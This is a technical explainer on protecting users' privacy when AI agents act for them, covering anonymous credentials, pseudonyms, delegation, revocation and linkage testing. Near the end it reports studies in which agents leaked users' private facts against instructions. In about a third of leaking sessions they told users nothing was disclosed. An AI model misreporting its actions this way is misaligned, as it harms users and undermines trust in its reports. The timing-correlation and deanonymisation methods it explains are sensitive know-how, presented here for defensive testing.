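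### An operator that holds everyone's tokens

The operator of a hosted agent knows the blinding factors, just as it knows the random numbers behind blinded pseudonyms. If the operator also issues the tokens, the blind signature hides nothing from it.

A separate issuer helps, but the operator's deletion rule then has to cover tokens and blinding factors as well as pseudonyms. The job board has to keep a list of spent tokens for as long as they remain valid, so that people can't spend them twice, but the operator can delete each token after use.

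If the operator put all tokens in one pool and used any of them for any user, the tokens would reveal nothing about individuals, but the job board could no longer limit one person's requests. With ACT, one abuser could make everybody lose their shared credits, which is close to blocking the whole product.

A better arrangement is to keep the tokens on the user's phone, as with per-service keys, and give the agent a few for each task. The phone would then also choose the blinding factors.

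Services also have to trust the operator to count honestly when it acts as attester. The operator has a commercial reason to be generous, because customers will complain if their agents run out of tokens. Cloudflare says the issuer can stop trusting an operator that approves too many tokens. That threat is credible against a start-up, but less so against a product with 50 million users, because cutting it off would also lock out all of its honest customers.

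## Delegating with anonymous credentials

A service that accepts an anonymous token learns only that some issuer approved the token's holder. Before the airline holds a seat without payment on Wednesday, it may also want to know whether the agent is allowed to book flights and to spend enough for the fare. An ordinary delegation token has fields for these permissions, but showing it also reveals the identifier `user-48213`.

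An anonymous credential lets the agent prove chosen facts from signed data without showing the data itself or any other value that stays the same from one proof to the next. The agent can use one credential hundreds of times, and neither the services nor the issuer can recognise the agent from the proofs, even if they pool their records.

### Hidden fields under a repeated signature

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines a simpler format, SD-JWT. It is a signed token that lets an agent reveal some fields and withhold others, but it doesn't stop tracking. The issuer hashes each field together with a random salt, then signs the list of hashes. To reveal a field, the agent sends its value and salt, and the service recomputes the hash. The service can't guess the other fields because it never receives their salts.

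Suppose the agent reveals one field to the job board and a different one to the airline:

```
job board  may=search-jobs  hashes=5b0e,c91a,77d3  signature=Zk4p  key=m8Yt
airline    limit=413        hashes=5b0e,c91a,77d3  signature=Zk4p  key=m8Yt
```

Services can link two uses of the same credential even if the revealed fields have nothing in common, because everything else the agent presents is the same. *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (Lehmann, 2026) points to the repeated signature and public key, and *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026) adds that each salted hash is also an identifier. The agent therefore needs batch issuance, which gives every copy of the credential new salts, a new signature and a new key. Lehmann calls this expensive and cumbersome, and it still doesn't protect the user from an issuer that colludes with a service.

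### A BBS credential in small numbers

BBS, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, is a signature scheme built for credentials that are shown repeatedly. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how an issuer signs many fields with one short signature, and how the holder proves they have that signature while revealing whichever fields they choose. The example here uses the equations in *VeilFL* (2026), with numbers that wrap around at 101.

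To issue the credential, the issuer turns the fields into numbers and combines them with public constants. Let the permission to book flights have the code 4, and let the user's secret be 12:

```
M = 6 + 5×4 + 2×12 = 50
```

The issuer's private key is 20. The issuer picks a number for this credential, say 5, and computes A = 50 ÷ (20 + 5) = 2. The signature is the numbers 2 and 5. In the real scheme, the user sends the secret, here 12, in disguised form, so the issuer never sees it.

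Showing those two numbers would make the agent as easy to track as SD-JWT does, so the agent randomises them first. It picks two new random numbers, *r* and *t*, for each visit and sends three results:

| | *r*, *t* | D = 50 × *t* | A′ = 2 × *r* × *t* | B′ = *r* × D − 5 × A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 3, 4 | 99 | 24 | 76 |
| Pharmacy | 7, 5 | 48 | 70 | 87 |

Each service checks that B′ is 20 times A′. For the airline, 24 × 20 = 480, which wraps around to 76. The services don't know the issuer's private key, 20, but an operation on elliptic curves called a pairing lets them check the multiplication with the issuer's public key. With numbers this small, the airline could find the private key by division, but a real curve prevents this.

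The two rows share no values. As with a blind signature, the airline's numbers fit every valid credential equally well, so extra computing power doesn't help anyone work out whose credential was used.

The agent still has to prove that it knows the numbers behind these results, because anyone who had seen 24 and 76 could double both and pass the check. If the agent reveals the permission and hides the secret, the airline computes 6 + 5 × 4 = 26 from the public part. The agent then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows hidden numbers for which both equations hold:

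```
B′ = r × D − e × A′
26 = D ÷ t − 2 × secret
```

Lehmann estimates that a BBS proof takes about 10 milliseconds and 1 kilobyte. Slides by Tessaro list BBS work at four standards bodies, beginning with an ISO standard from 2013. Even so, adoption has been slow. Lehmann gives two reasons why Europe's identity wallets don't use anonymous credentials yet. Regulated uses need approved, standardised cryptography, and the wallets must tie credentials to a key in the phone's security chip. Those chips support only ECDSA, an older signature method that works on different curves from BBS.

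### Proving facts from an ordinary credential

An issuer that already signs with ECDSA doesn't have to change anything. The holder can keep the signed credential private and prove in zero knowledge that it would pass a program's checks. For a digital driving licence, the program hashes the licence, checks the issuer's signature and compares the birth date with today's date. The proof software turns this program into a large system of equations and shows that hidden values solve it.

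Proofs of this kind are no longer slow. In Kaviani and Setty's tests on a machine with 16 virtual processors, their Vega system proved a person's age from a 1,920-byte licence in 92 milliseconds, and checking the 108-kilobyte proof took 23 milliseconds. On the same task, Google's Longfellow took 5.4 times as long to prove and 10.6 times as long to check. Another system, Crescent, took 182 milliseconds to prove, but it needs a trusted setup, in which several parties generate shared parameters and everyone else has to trust at least one of them. According to *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025), Crescent also has to prepare each licence once, which takes 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes.

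Phones are slower than such machines. In the same comparison, the original version of Longfellow took 1.17 seconds to create a proof on a Pixel 6 and 0.68 seconds to check it. Frigo, shelat and colleagues (2026), in *libZK*, have since sped it up by more than 20%. On a recent Mac, they proved possession of a single ECDSA signature in 16.7 milliseconds, which they describe as close to the speed of BBS. A proof for a full licence also requires a lot of hashing.

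Lehmann disagrees with Frigo and colleagues about which approach to build on. She finds proofs over ECDSA very complex, which makes them hard to secure, certify and extend. She accepts ECDSA in the phone's chip for now, because hardware is hard to change, but argues that issuers could switch to BBS because they run servers. Frigo and colleagues reply that device binding and older credentials rule BBS out, and that the EU, Apple and Google would rather not deploy new elliptic-curve schemes that a quantum computer could break. They add that three security reviews found no problem with their proof method, and that its core code is much shorter than a library for the curve BBS uses.

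An agent operator's choice between ECDSA and BBS may depend mostly on who issues the credential. A government licence is signed with ECDSA, which the operator can't change. An operator that issues its own delegation credentials can choose BBS and save about 100 kilobytes per request.

### A pseudonym that the issuer can't compute

The clinic has to recognise its patient, and a proof that looks new every time prevents that. Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, add a pseudonym that the holder derives from the secret in the credential. In the notation used for direct anonymous attestation, it is:

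```
pseudonym = H(service)^secret
```

H hashes the service's name to a point on the curve. With the small numbers from the UPPRESSO login example (7 for the job board, 10 for the clinic and 12 for the user's secret), the pseudonyms are again 84 and 19. Each service always gets the same pseudonym for a given user, but the two services can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same user, for the same reason as in UPPRESSO.

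In UPPRESSO and BISON, the issuer can find the user behind a pseudonym by trying every account. Here it can't, because it doesn't know the credential's secret, which is the sum of a number the user picked and a number the issuer added without seeing the user's. The issuer's number makes each credential's secret different, so a thief who copies a user's number can't get a credential with the same pseudonyms.

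The job board also needs proof that 84 comes from the secret in a signed credential. The agent can prove that it knows the 12 as follows:

1. It picks a random number, 30, and sends 30 × 7 = 210, which wraps around to 8.
2. The job board replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The agent answers 30 + 3 × 12 = 66.
4. The job board checks that 66 × 7 equals 8 + 3 × 84. Both wrap around to 58.

Someone who didn't know the secret couldn't answer an unpredictable challenge. The answer doesn't reveal the secret, since a secret of 20 and a random number of 6 would also produce 66. BBS handles its hidden fields the same way. The agent uses the same random number in both proofs, so the same 66 has to satisfy both, which ties the pseudonym to the signed secret. In practice, the agent computes the challenge with a hash, which saves a round trip.

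An abuser with one credential gets only one pseudonym at each service, so the job board can block that pseudonym. The designer controls how long the job board can recognise a user by choosing what goes into H. If the input is the service's name and the month, the pseudonym changes every month. The agent has to check the name against the site's verified address, because two services that both use the name `partners.example` would get the same pseudonym.

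### Ways to give the agent authority

So far the agent has held the user's own credential, which is the crudest way to delegate. Services can't tell the difference, so the clinic, for example, sees its usual patient. But the agent can prove every fact in the credential to anyone. The user can't give it narrower limits or an earlier expiry, and can end its access only by revoking their own credential. If the agent is hosted, its operator could also compute the user's pseudonym at a support forum the agent has never visited, and later use it to identify posts the user wrote personally. A credential tied to the phone's chip can't be lent this way, because the key can't leave the chip.

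An issuer can give the agent its own credential instead, with a separate secret, fewer permissions and a short lifetime. *AI Identity* reports that the company Indicio already issues credentials directly to agents. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent with a BBS certificate can prove that its trust level exceeds a threshold without revealing the level. Each proof took 14.7 milliseconds to make and 13.8 to check. Checking a proof took about 142 times as long as checking an ordinary signature, but the delay is still too short to matter here.

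However, the issuer learns about each delegation. If it signs "may search jobs", it knows the user is planning a job search, however private the later proofs are. A broader permission, such as "may search and compare", would tell it less. The agent's separate secret also gives the agent a new pseudonym at the clinic, so the clinic would not connect it with the user. The user can fix this by proving once to the clinic that they hold both credentials.

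The user's device can also make each proof. Microsoft's *Vega*, an article accompanying Kaviani and Setty's paper, describes an agent that carries proofs such as "my principal is over 18" without holding the credential. The agent passes the service's fresh random number to the phone. The phone's chip signs the number, and the phone returns a proof that covers this signature and hides the chip's key. Most of the work doesn't depend on the service, so the phone can do it once and refresh the result with new randomness for each proof.

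This exposes the least, because a hijacked agent gets only one proof for one session, and an operator that keeps a copy can't make another from it. But the phone has to be reachable, and a user who must approve dozens of requests a day will soon approve them all without reading. It's better to set a rule on the phone, such as "prove a spending limit to airlines this week, and ask me about anything else". The phone should include the service's name in what it signs, so that a malicious site can't use the proof at another service.

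If the phone will be off for long periods, the user can hand over part of their authority in advance. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) proposes arranging identifiers in a tree, so that a user can give a surrogate one branch. The surrogate can then make proofs alone, but only for the identifiers on that branch.

### Hiding a chain of delegations

None of these methods handles an agent that delegates work to others. When the user's agent hires a travel agency to book a flight, an AIP token shows the airline every earlier step in the delegation. A delegatable anonymous credential replaces that history with a proof that some valid chain of delegation exists. The user derives a narrower credential for the agent, and the agent derives a narrower one still for the agency, without going back to the issuer. The agency then proves to the airline that its authority comes from a trusted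 issuer, without identifying the user or the agent.

The chain has to start with an issuer that many people share. If it started with the user's own key, the airline would need that key to check the proof, and the key would identify the user.

Chase and Lysyanskaya showed in 2006 that such credentials were possible, but the size of theirs got out of hand after a few steps. Belenkiy and colleagues brought this down in 2009 to a proof that grows in proportion to the number of steps, by using proofs that each new holder can randomise. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, compare the designs since then with their own, called Proof-Carrying Credentials:

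| Design | Proof shown to the service | What else comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Belenkiy and colleagues, 2009 | Grows with each step | The last holder learns the length of the chain |
| Camenisch and colleagues, 2017 | Grows with each step | The last holder sees earlier holders' keys and permissions |
| Mir, Slamanig and colleagues, 2023 | Grows with each step, though the signature doesn't | The last holder learns the length of the chain |
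| Mir, Slamanig and Mayrhofer, 2024 | Depends on the number of permissions | The service learns the length of the chain |
| PCC, November 2026 | Same size at every length | The last holder learns who delegated to it, but not the earlier steps |

In PCC, the last holder keeps a single proof, whereas in the earlier designs it keeps material from each step and proves statements about all of it. When the agent delegates to the travel agency, it makes a new proof that the previous proof was valid, that the agent signed this handover, and that the new permissions are no wider than the old ones. The agency's proof therefore covers the whole chain, although the agency has no list of who was in it.

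On a desktop computer, Wang and colleagues measured these costs for chains of 1 to 16 steps:

| | Elliptic-curve version | Hash-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Proof sent to the service | 7.3 KB | 158 KB |
| Time to add one delegation | 4.4 to 4.8 s | 1.03 s |
| Time to check | about 36 ms | 3.8 ms |

None of the figures increased as the chain got longer. In separate tests of the hash-based approach, making the final proof took 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, depending on the security settings.

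The week's errands need one or two delegations, and PCC offers little gain in speed for chains that short. Under the stricter of two settings, a simpler program that checked the actual chain was faster for up to two steps. PCC's advantage here is that the travel agency learns less. Its security also requires a demanding assumption, that an extractor could recover a whole valid chain from any accepted new proof. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary proof security doesn't guarantee this. PCC is a promising prototype, but a designer who has to ship this year should probably have the phone approve each proof.

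### What a true statement gives away

Even a proof that leaks nothing else reveals the fact it proves. Suppose a user sets the agent's spending limit to 413 euros, the amount left in this month's budget. The agent reveals this limit when it buys salary data from a job board on Tuesday and again when it buys a flight on Wednesday. If one in 20,000 of the agent product's 50 million users has a limit of exactly 413 euros, the limit gives 14.3 bits of identifying information, and 2,500 users share it. But only 3,000 of the product's users searched the job board this week, and on average only 0.15 others among them would have the same limit. The airline has the user's name, so the two companies can link that name to the job search by comparing records.

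The agent could instead prove that the limit lies between 0 and 500 euros. If 60% of users have a limit in that band, this reveals only 0.7 bits, and about 1,800 of the job board's 3,000 visitors fit. To prove it, the agent uses the method from Anonymous Credit Tokens and shows that two hidden numbers each fit into nine binary digits:

```
limit          413  =  110011101
500 − limit     87  =  001010111
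```

The proof needs the second number because a limit of 505 would also fit into nine digits, but 500 − 505 is negative and wouldn't. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) names Bulletproofs as an efficient way to make these range proofs without a trusted setup.

The band doesn't show whether the agent can buy a particular ticket, though. An agent with a limit of 413 euros can prove that its limit is between 0 and 500 and still not be allowed to buy a ticket for 450. For a ticket at 180 euros, the agent should instead prove that 413 − 180 isn't negative. This works well for one price, but if the airline can ask about any price, it can start at 250, halve the remaining range each time, and find the exact limit in nine questions. It could then raise the fare to match. The agent should therefore provide this proof only for an offer it has already decided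 to accept.

The user could also have the issuer sign a standard limit of 500 and let the phone enforce the user's actual, lower limit. The credential then reveals almost nothing, but if the phone's check fails, it won't stop a faulty agent from spending 450.

Neither version limits the week's total spending. The agent can show the credential to three shops that don't know about each other and spend up to 413 euros at each. Limiting the total requires something that decreases as the agent spends, such as the hidden balance in Anonymous Credit Tokens.

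Permissions can be as revealing as amounts. "May book flights" is common, but "may book same-day returns with a medical device" could describe a few dozen people. Issuers should sign permissions from a short shared list and leave the details to the request. An exact expiry time can also help identify the user, so the agent should prove only that the credential hasn't expired. The number of hidden fields can help identify the user too. In Kalos and Bernstein's design, a service can work out that number from the length of a proof, so an issuer should give everyone the same number of fields and fill the unused ones with blanks.

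An uncommon issuer is harder to hide, because a service normally checks the proof with that issuer's public key. *Aggregate Signatures with Versatile Randomization and Issuer-Hiding Multi-Authority Anonymous Credentials* (Mir, Bauer and colleagues, 2023) offers a remedy called issuer hiding, in which the holder proves that one of the issuers the service accepts signed the credential, without showing which one. This isn't a standard part of BBS. A prototype in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) uses existing BBS software and lacks both issuer hiding and delegation. Until software with issuer hiding is common, the user should avoid an employer's credential for the job search, just as they should avoid an employer's login.

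### Revoking a credential without a visible number

If the user dismisses the agent, services have to stop accepting its credential. Issuers usually publish a list of revoked serial numbers, but then the agent has to show its serial number to every service, and the number becomes an identifier.

Accumulators avoid this. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed them for anonymous credentials in 2002. An accumulator is one short value that stands for all the valid serial numbers together. Suppose three credentials have the numbers 4, 6 and 9, and the issuer's secret for this purpose is 3. The issuer adds 3 to each number and multiplies the results:

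```
7 × 9 × 12 = 756  ->  49
```

It publishes 49 and gives the holder of number 4 a witness, which is the product of the other two, 9 × 12 = 108, or 7 after wrapping around. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it knows a signed serial number and a witness that satisfy witness × (number + 3) = 49. The service learns that the credential is still valid without seeing the serial number or the witness.

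To revoke number 9, the issuer removes its factor and publishes 7 × 9 = 63 along with the revoked number. The holder of number 4 can update their witness without contacting anyone. The new witness is (7 − 63) ÷ (9 − 4) = 9, which is valid because 9 × 7 = 63. The holder of number 9 would need 63 ÷ 12, which only the issuer can compute on a real curve.

An agent that asked the issuer for its own update just before each visit would reveal to the issuer when it was active. Instead, it should download the same public list as everyone else at a fixed time, perhaps once a day. With daily updates, a dismissed agent may keep working for up to a day. Services should accept only the newest value, because an agent that used an older one would stand out. Dock's *Verification with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a software library that combines BBS, accumulators and range proofs in one proof, so designers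 don't have to build this from scratch.

The agent's credential needs its own serial number, or dismissing the agent would also revoke the user's credential. Revocation is less well supported for long delegation chains. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work, so PCC credentials need to be short-lived. A 2025 design by Xie and colleagues supports revocation along a chain, but its proofs grow with each delegation.

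### What a quantum computer would break

Cryptographers expect a large quantum computer to be able to do the division on elliptic curves that protects most of these schemes. The consequences depend on what the agent has shown:

| What the agent showed | Could an attacker forge new proofs? | Could services link past visits? |
|---|---|---|
| BBS proof | Yes | No |
| BBS proof with a pseudonym from one secret | Yes | Yes, if they pool pseudonyms |
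| Longfellow proof over an ECDSA credential | Yes, by forging the credential | No, as long as the hash function holds |
| PCC proof, hash-based version | No, under the stated assumptions | No, under the stated assumptions |

Forgery becomes a problem only once an attacker has a quantum computer, so issuers can prepare by switching to quantum-resistant signatures before then. Frigo and colleagues proved possession of a signature made with one such standard, ML-DSA-44, in 858 milliseconds on a Mac. That is about 50 times as long as for an ECDSA signature, but fast enough for an agent.

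Nobody can restore unlinkability once it is lost, because the services already have the logs. A plain BBS proof avoids this risk because its values fit every credential equally well, but a pseudonym does not. Working modulo 101, an attacker who can divide gets 84 ÷ 7 = 12 from the job board's log and 19 ÷ 10 = 12 from the clinic's, and knows that both pseudonyms belong to one person. The IETF's Privacy Pass group abandoned ARC over this kind of weakness.

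Kalos and Bernstein propose computing each pseudonym from several secrets, mixed differently for each service. With ten secrets, even a quantum attacker who compared pseudonyms from up to ten services would learn nothing about whether they belong to the same user, although the draft doesn't yet include the security proof. Each extra secret adds 32 bytes to every proof, so protection across 100 services adds about 3 kilobytes. Services can see how many secrets a user has, so everyone should have the same number.

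Longfellow relies entirely on SHA-256, so a serious break of that hash function could allow both forgery and the linking of past visits. Cryptographers consider such a break much less likely than a break of elliptic curves.

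## Testing for links through network, timing and content

If an agent shows the job board and the airline a flawless anonymous credential but connects to both from the user's home network address, the two sites may still be able to match the user by that address. The cryptography protects only the values inside the credential. Once the tokens no longer link users, the tester should try to match users across the two test sites by everything else the sites receive, including network address, timing and content.

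### The matching test

The tester sets up two users who differ as real people do in their devices, home networks, histories and ways of writing. In each round, both users send the same agent to both sites, which stand in for the job board and the airline. The sites record the network address, the opening messages of each connection, every header and cookie, whatever scripts can read about the browser, every click and keystroke, the text and the times. A colleague who doesn't know which user is which then tries to match the airline visits to the job searches.

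A colleague who guesses will be right about half the time. One who gets 15 of 20 rounds right has probably found a leak, since guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. But 20 rounds can't show that a scheme is safe. The random error in the measured advantage is about 1/√*n* after *n* rounds, so it takes around 40,000 rounds to tell an advantage of 0.01 from zero. Few testers will pay for that many, because every visit requires running a language model. They can use the test to find leaks, but they still need the operator's counts of how many users share each value.

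Running the test twice helps. In the first run, both users send the same scripted errand, so any match must come from the network, the browser or the timing. In the second, they send their own errands, so a match can also come from wording or facts. If the colleague succeeds, the tester changes one thing at a time. The usual remedies are a shared proxy, which forwards many users' requests from the same addresses; a fresh browser profile; and a data filter, which removes personal facts that the service doesn't need.

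| Signal | Shared proxy | Fresh browser profile | Data filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Hides it among the proxy's users | No change | No change |
| Connection and browser fingerprint | Usually no change | Little change | No change |
| Cookies | No change | Removes them | No change |
| Identifiers inside links | No change | No change | Removes the ones it knows |
| Timing | No change unless it delays requests | No change | No change |
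| Delivery address | No change | No change | Withholds it where nobody delivers anything |
| Wording | No change | No change | Can rewrite it in a standard form |
| Facts the agent volunteers | No change | No change unless the agent's memory is cleared too | Removes them if it runs before the agent reads them |

### Network addresses and what the network sees

A hosted agent's requests come from the operator's addresses, which act somewhat like a shared proxy. An agent on a laptop needs a shared proxy, and the tester should check that the proxy doesn't give each customer a fixed address, which would identify the user just as effectively as their home IP address did.

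A proxy also hides the sites an agent visits from the internet provider but reveals them to the proxy's operator. The experiment by Jeong and colleagues shows how much such an observer could learn from a research agent. They gave a language model five example prompts, each with the domains an agent had visited for it, then asked it to reconstruct 20 unseen prompts from their domains alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for matching the originals' purpose. To test whether the model could guess personal traits, they simulated a week of browsing by invented people. Its guesses scored 0.98 for health insurance status and 0.88 for employment status.

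Jeong and colleagues tested two defences, both of which still left a good deal of information exposed. When the agent ran five decoy prompts alongside each real one, the score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.565, but the agent had to do six jobs instead of one. Using fewer sites seems to be a better trade-off. When the agent used a tenth of the domains, the score fell to 0.61, while a language model's rating of the agent's report fell only from 8.55 to 8.54.

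Someone on the user's own network can also learn about a hosted agent, even though it browses from elsewhere. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an eavesdropper who divides the encrypted traffic between user and agent into short time slices and trains a classifier to recognise which agent the user is using.

### Fingerprints of the connection and the browser

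When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. That list, the order of the browser's headers and many other small details form a fingerprint. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded these details on their own website, along with timing, mouse movements and keystrokes, while six agents each worked through the same pages 30 times. Their classifier identified the agent with 100% accuracy. One agent, Browser Use, was recognizable because 89% of its requests contained combinations of headers that no real browser produces.

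This identifies the product, which an agent that signs its requests reveals anyway. Whether it also identifies the user depends on where the agent runs. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) collected 1,000 visits from each of seven agents and had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. ChatGPT's hosted agent showed only seven browser fingerprints, which give about 1.4 bits of identifying information on average. As with chip IDs, even those bits reveal nothing about the user if the operator assigns machines at random. The students' computers showed 57 fingerprints, or about 5.5 bits, which is close to the maximum for a group that small.

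Local agents mostly expose the fingerprint of the machine they run on. Three of them looked identical on the same Mac. A fresh browser profile wouldn't have changed the fingerprint much, since the screen size, fonts and processor stay the same. But Skyvern, an open-source agent, reported the same screen size and time zone on a Mac and a Linux computer, so a local agent can replace at least some of these values with standard ones.

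Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues in which 150,000 people lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session because of how they browsed. An agent hides the user's typing rhythm by replacing it with its own. ChatGPT's agent pastes text, for example, and Claude's usually fills in a field without pressing any keys. The user's rhythm shows again if they take over to type a password, and the choice of pages may still reflect their habits.

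### Cookies and links

A hosted browser that keeps its cookies all week can be tracked like any other browser. *Invisible Trails?* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of websites have some kind of tracking script. If a job board and a pharmacy use the same script, its third-party cookie can link the two visits.

Starting every errand with an empty profile prevents this, but it also logs the user out of the clinic's site. A separate profile for each service is more practical. The agent can keep the clinic's profile for years and delete the job board's after each search.

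Links can carry identifiers even when the agent's profile is empty. Newsletter links often contain a code that identifies the subscriber, and the user may paste such a link into the agent. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested what AI search services do with these codes. OpenAI and xAI kept every one. Anthropic dropped three common tracking codes before fetching the page but kept two others, `mc_eid` and `uid`. No account received a page personalised for another, but the website still received the codes that the services kept. A tester should include a link with a subscriber code among the errands.

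### Matching pseudonyms by timing

Services can match users by timing even if their records share no identifier. Suppose a job board and an airline each have 100,000 agent users under per-service pseudonyms. Each user visits once a week, at times spread evenly, so each service gets a visit about every six seconds. One user's agent finds an advert for a job in another city and checks flights there within 30 seconds. If the two services pool their logs, they'll find about six airline users in those 30 seconds, one of whom is the job seeker.

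The next time the agent does such a joint task, a wrong candidate stays on the list only by coinciding again. The chance of that is 5 in 100,000:

```
after one joint task     100,000 × 0.00005  =  5 wrong candidates
after two joint tasks          5 × 0.00005  =  0.00025
```

Two joint tasks are therefore enough to match the pseudonyms, and the airline's pseudonym is attached to a name. The services don't have to know in advance which visits belong together. If the user makes 20 visits and any two may count, there are 190 pairs, but the expected number of wrong candidates is still only about 0.05.

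They can also do this to all users at once. If each user made two visits to each service, the calculation would produce about 25 wrong matches in total. Even if only 1,000 people used both services, correct matches would outnumber wrong ones by 40 to 1.

The weakest assumption is that visits are independent. Many people will have their agents run at nine every morning, so their visits will coincide repeatedly. If a wrong candidate who matched once has a 1% chance of matching the next time, two joint tasks leave 0.05 wrong candidates on average and three leave 0.0005. The attack might therefore take three or four tasks, so it could still work against someone who looks for work for six weeks.

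Shi and colleagues built a related attack using a tracking company's log, in which tracking IDs replace names. They start with a person's known account on one site and compare its public posting times with the log to find the matching ID. They then compare that ID's visits to a second site with the posting times of accounts there. Two services that pool their own logs can do this without the tracking company.

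The calculation depends on stable pseudonyms. If the job board accepts single-use anonymous tokens, it can't tell that two searches came from the same user, so the second coincidence doesn't narrow down the first, and the best guess still has a one in six chance of being right. If the pseudonym changes every month, the services can only link the user through joint tasks from the same month.

### What delay and batching cost

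The agent can also wait before it contacts the second service. With a random delay of up to an hour, the services have to consider everyone who visited the airline in that hour:

| Delay before the second service | Average wait | Wrong candidates after one joint task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0.00025 | Practically none |
| Random, up to 1 hour | 30 minutes | 595 | 3.5 | 0.02 |
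| Random, up to 24 hours | 12 hours | 14,300 | 2,040 | 290 |

Delaying by an hour protects the user for roughly one more joint task. Delaying by a day protects them until about the sixth, but few people will wait a day for a flight price.

With batching, the operator collects many users' requests and sends them together, say on the hour. The average wait and the number of candidates are the same as for the hourly random delay. But batching works only for a busy service. If the airline had 1,000 agent users, an hourly batch would contain requests from about six of them.

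The wait also adds up. If the agent goes back and forth between the job board and the airline five times, the hourly rule delays it by about two and a half hours, and the cheap seat may be gone by then. A blanket delay is therefore a poor default, and separating the errands that don't depend on each other involves less waiting. The agent can look for new job adverts at a random time overnight, when nobody is waiting, and search for flights when the user asks. The week's four errands take place on four different days, so their timing does little to help the services link them.

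### Delivery addresses and volunteered facts

Any two services that deliver to the user's home can match the address. A filter can withhold it from the job board, which doesn't need it, but the pharmacy needs somewhere to send the medicine. *Private Again* (2026) lists parcel lockers among the tools that already give shoppers some anonymity. If 2,000 of the agent's users collect parcels from the same locker, its address still reveals a lot about who the user might be, but far less than a home address does. A pharmacy may not be allowed to leave prescription medicine in a locker.

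The agent may also disclose facts that nobody asked for. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, each mixed with personal details irrelevant to the purchase. In one example, a recently divorced user wants glucose test strips. An agent can disclose the divorce by typing it into the search box or clicking on a filter for it. Over 1,080 runs, agents disclosed irrelevant facts five times as often through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through text. Instructions in the prompt didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

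The agents in that study used models that are now old, and another language model did the counting, but newer models behave similarly. *AgentTell*, the source of the earlier trade union example, covers 20 kinds of private fact and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. On the second website, a general option always worked just as well, and the user had told the agents not to share personal details. They still picked the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. Agents that had a different fact picked that same option only 1.2% of the time, so neither chance nor a bias toward certain options can explain the result.

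The tester also can't rely on what the agent reports. Agents leaked the fact in 56.7% of the sessions where they had written in their own notes that they wouldn't share it. In about a third of all leaking sessions, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

A filter that only checks outgoing text would miss most of this, because a click contains no text to check. It's better to filter what the agent knows before it starts. The agent using the job board should start with an empty context and receive only the job title and city, not Monday's clinic visit or the medical device. This may also improve the results. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant details beforehand, agents completed up to 17.9% more tasks. The drawback is that a person or program has to decide what is relevant to each task, since the medical device is irrelevant to the job board but essential to the airline.

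### Recognising people by what they write

Agents rewrite much of what their users say, which hides some of the users' writing style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewriting by language models most affects vocabulary and small words like "the" and "of", which analysts commonly use to tell writers apart. But the rewritten text has its own style, which can show which model wrote it. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) cites research in which a classifier told five chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy, and signs of the original model survived simple paraphrasing. For most users, this reveals only which product they use. An agent reveals more of the user's own style when it passes on sentences the user wrote, such as those in a cover letter.

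Rewriting a text doesn't remove the facts in it, and language models have made it cheap to identify people from such facts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), and nine in ten of the answers it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

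They also built a method for matching two large sets of profiles. A language model extracts identifying details from each person's text, a search finds the most similar profiles in the other set, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and either picks one or returns no match. When they tuned the method so that 99% of its matches were right, it linked 45.1% of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method. It linked only 2.8% of people's accounts across film forums on Reddit.

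The 67% probably overstates the risk to a careful user because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link to their LinkedIn page from a forum aren't trying very hard to hide. The researchers also had whole posting histories, while a single job search is a few lines long. Six weeks of searches under one pseudonym come closer to a posting history. They might show a profession, a salary, two cities and a moving deadline, all stated more plainly than most people would state them on a forum.

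A tester can borrow this set-up for the second run of the matching test, using a few hundred invented users with realistic errands instead of two users, and a language model to do the matching. The model should be free to decline to match a user. The tester then reports how many users were matched and how many of the matches were right, because a service that reliably links only 3% of its users still exposes them.

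### Trackers on the operator's own pages

Users often give an agent its instructions on a web page that has advertising trackers. In September 2026, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish institute, completed *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study of nine AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They recorded what the services' websites and Android apps sent to other companies under different subscriptions and cookie choices.

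All nine services included at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and the study found 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material from conversations, such as their web addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots, often along with a lasting user identifier. Refusing cookies still left 80.8% of the outside services active, according to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*.

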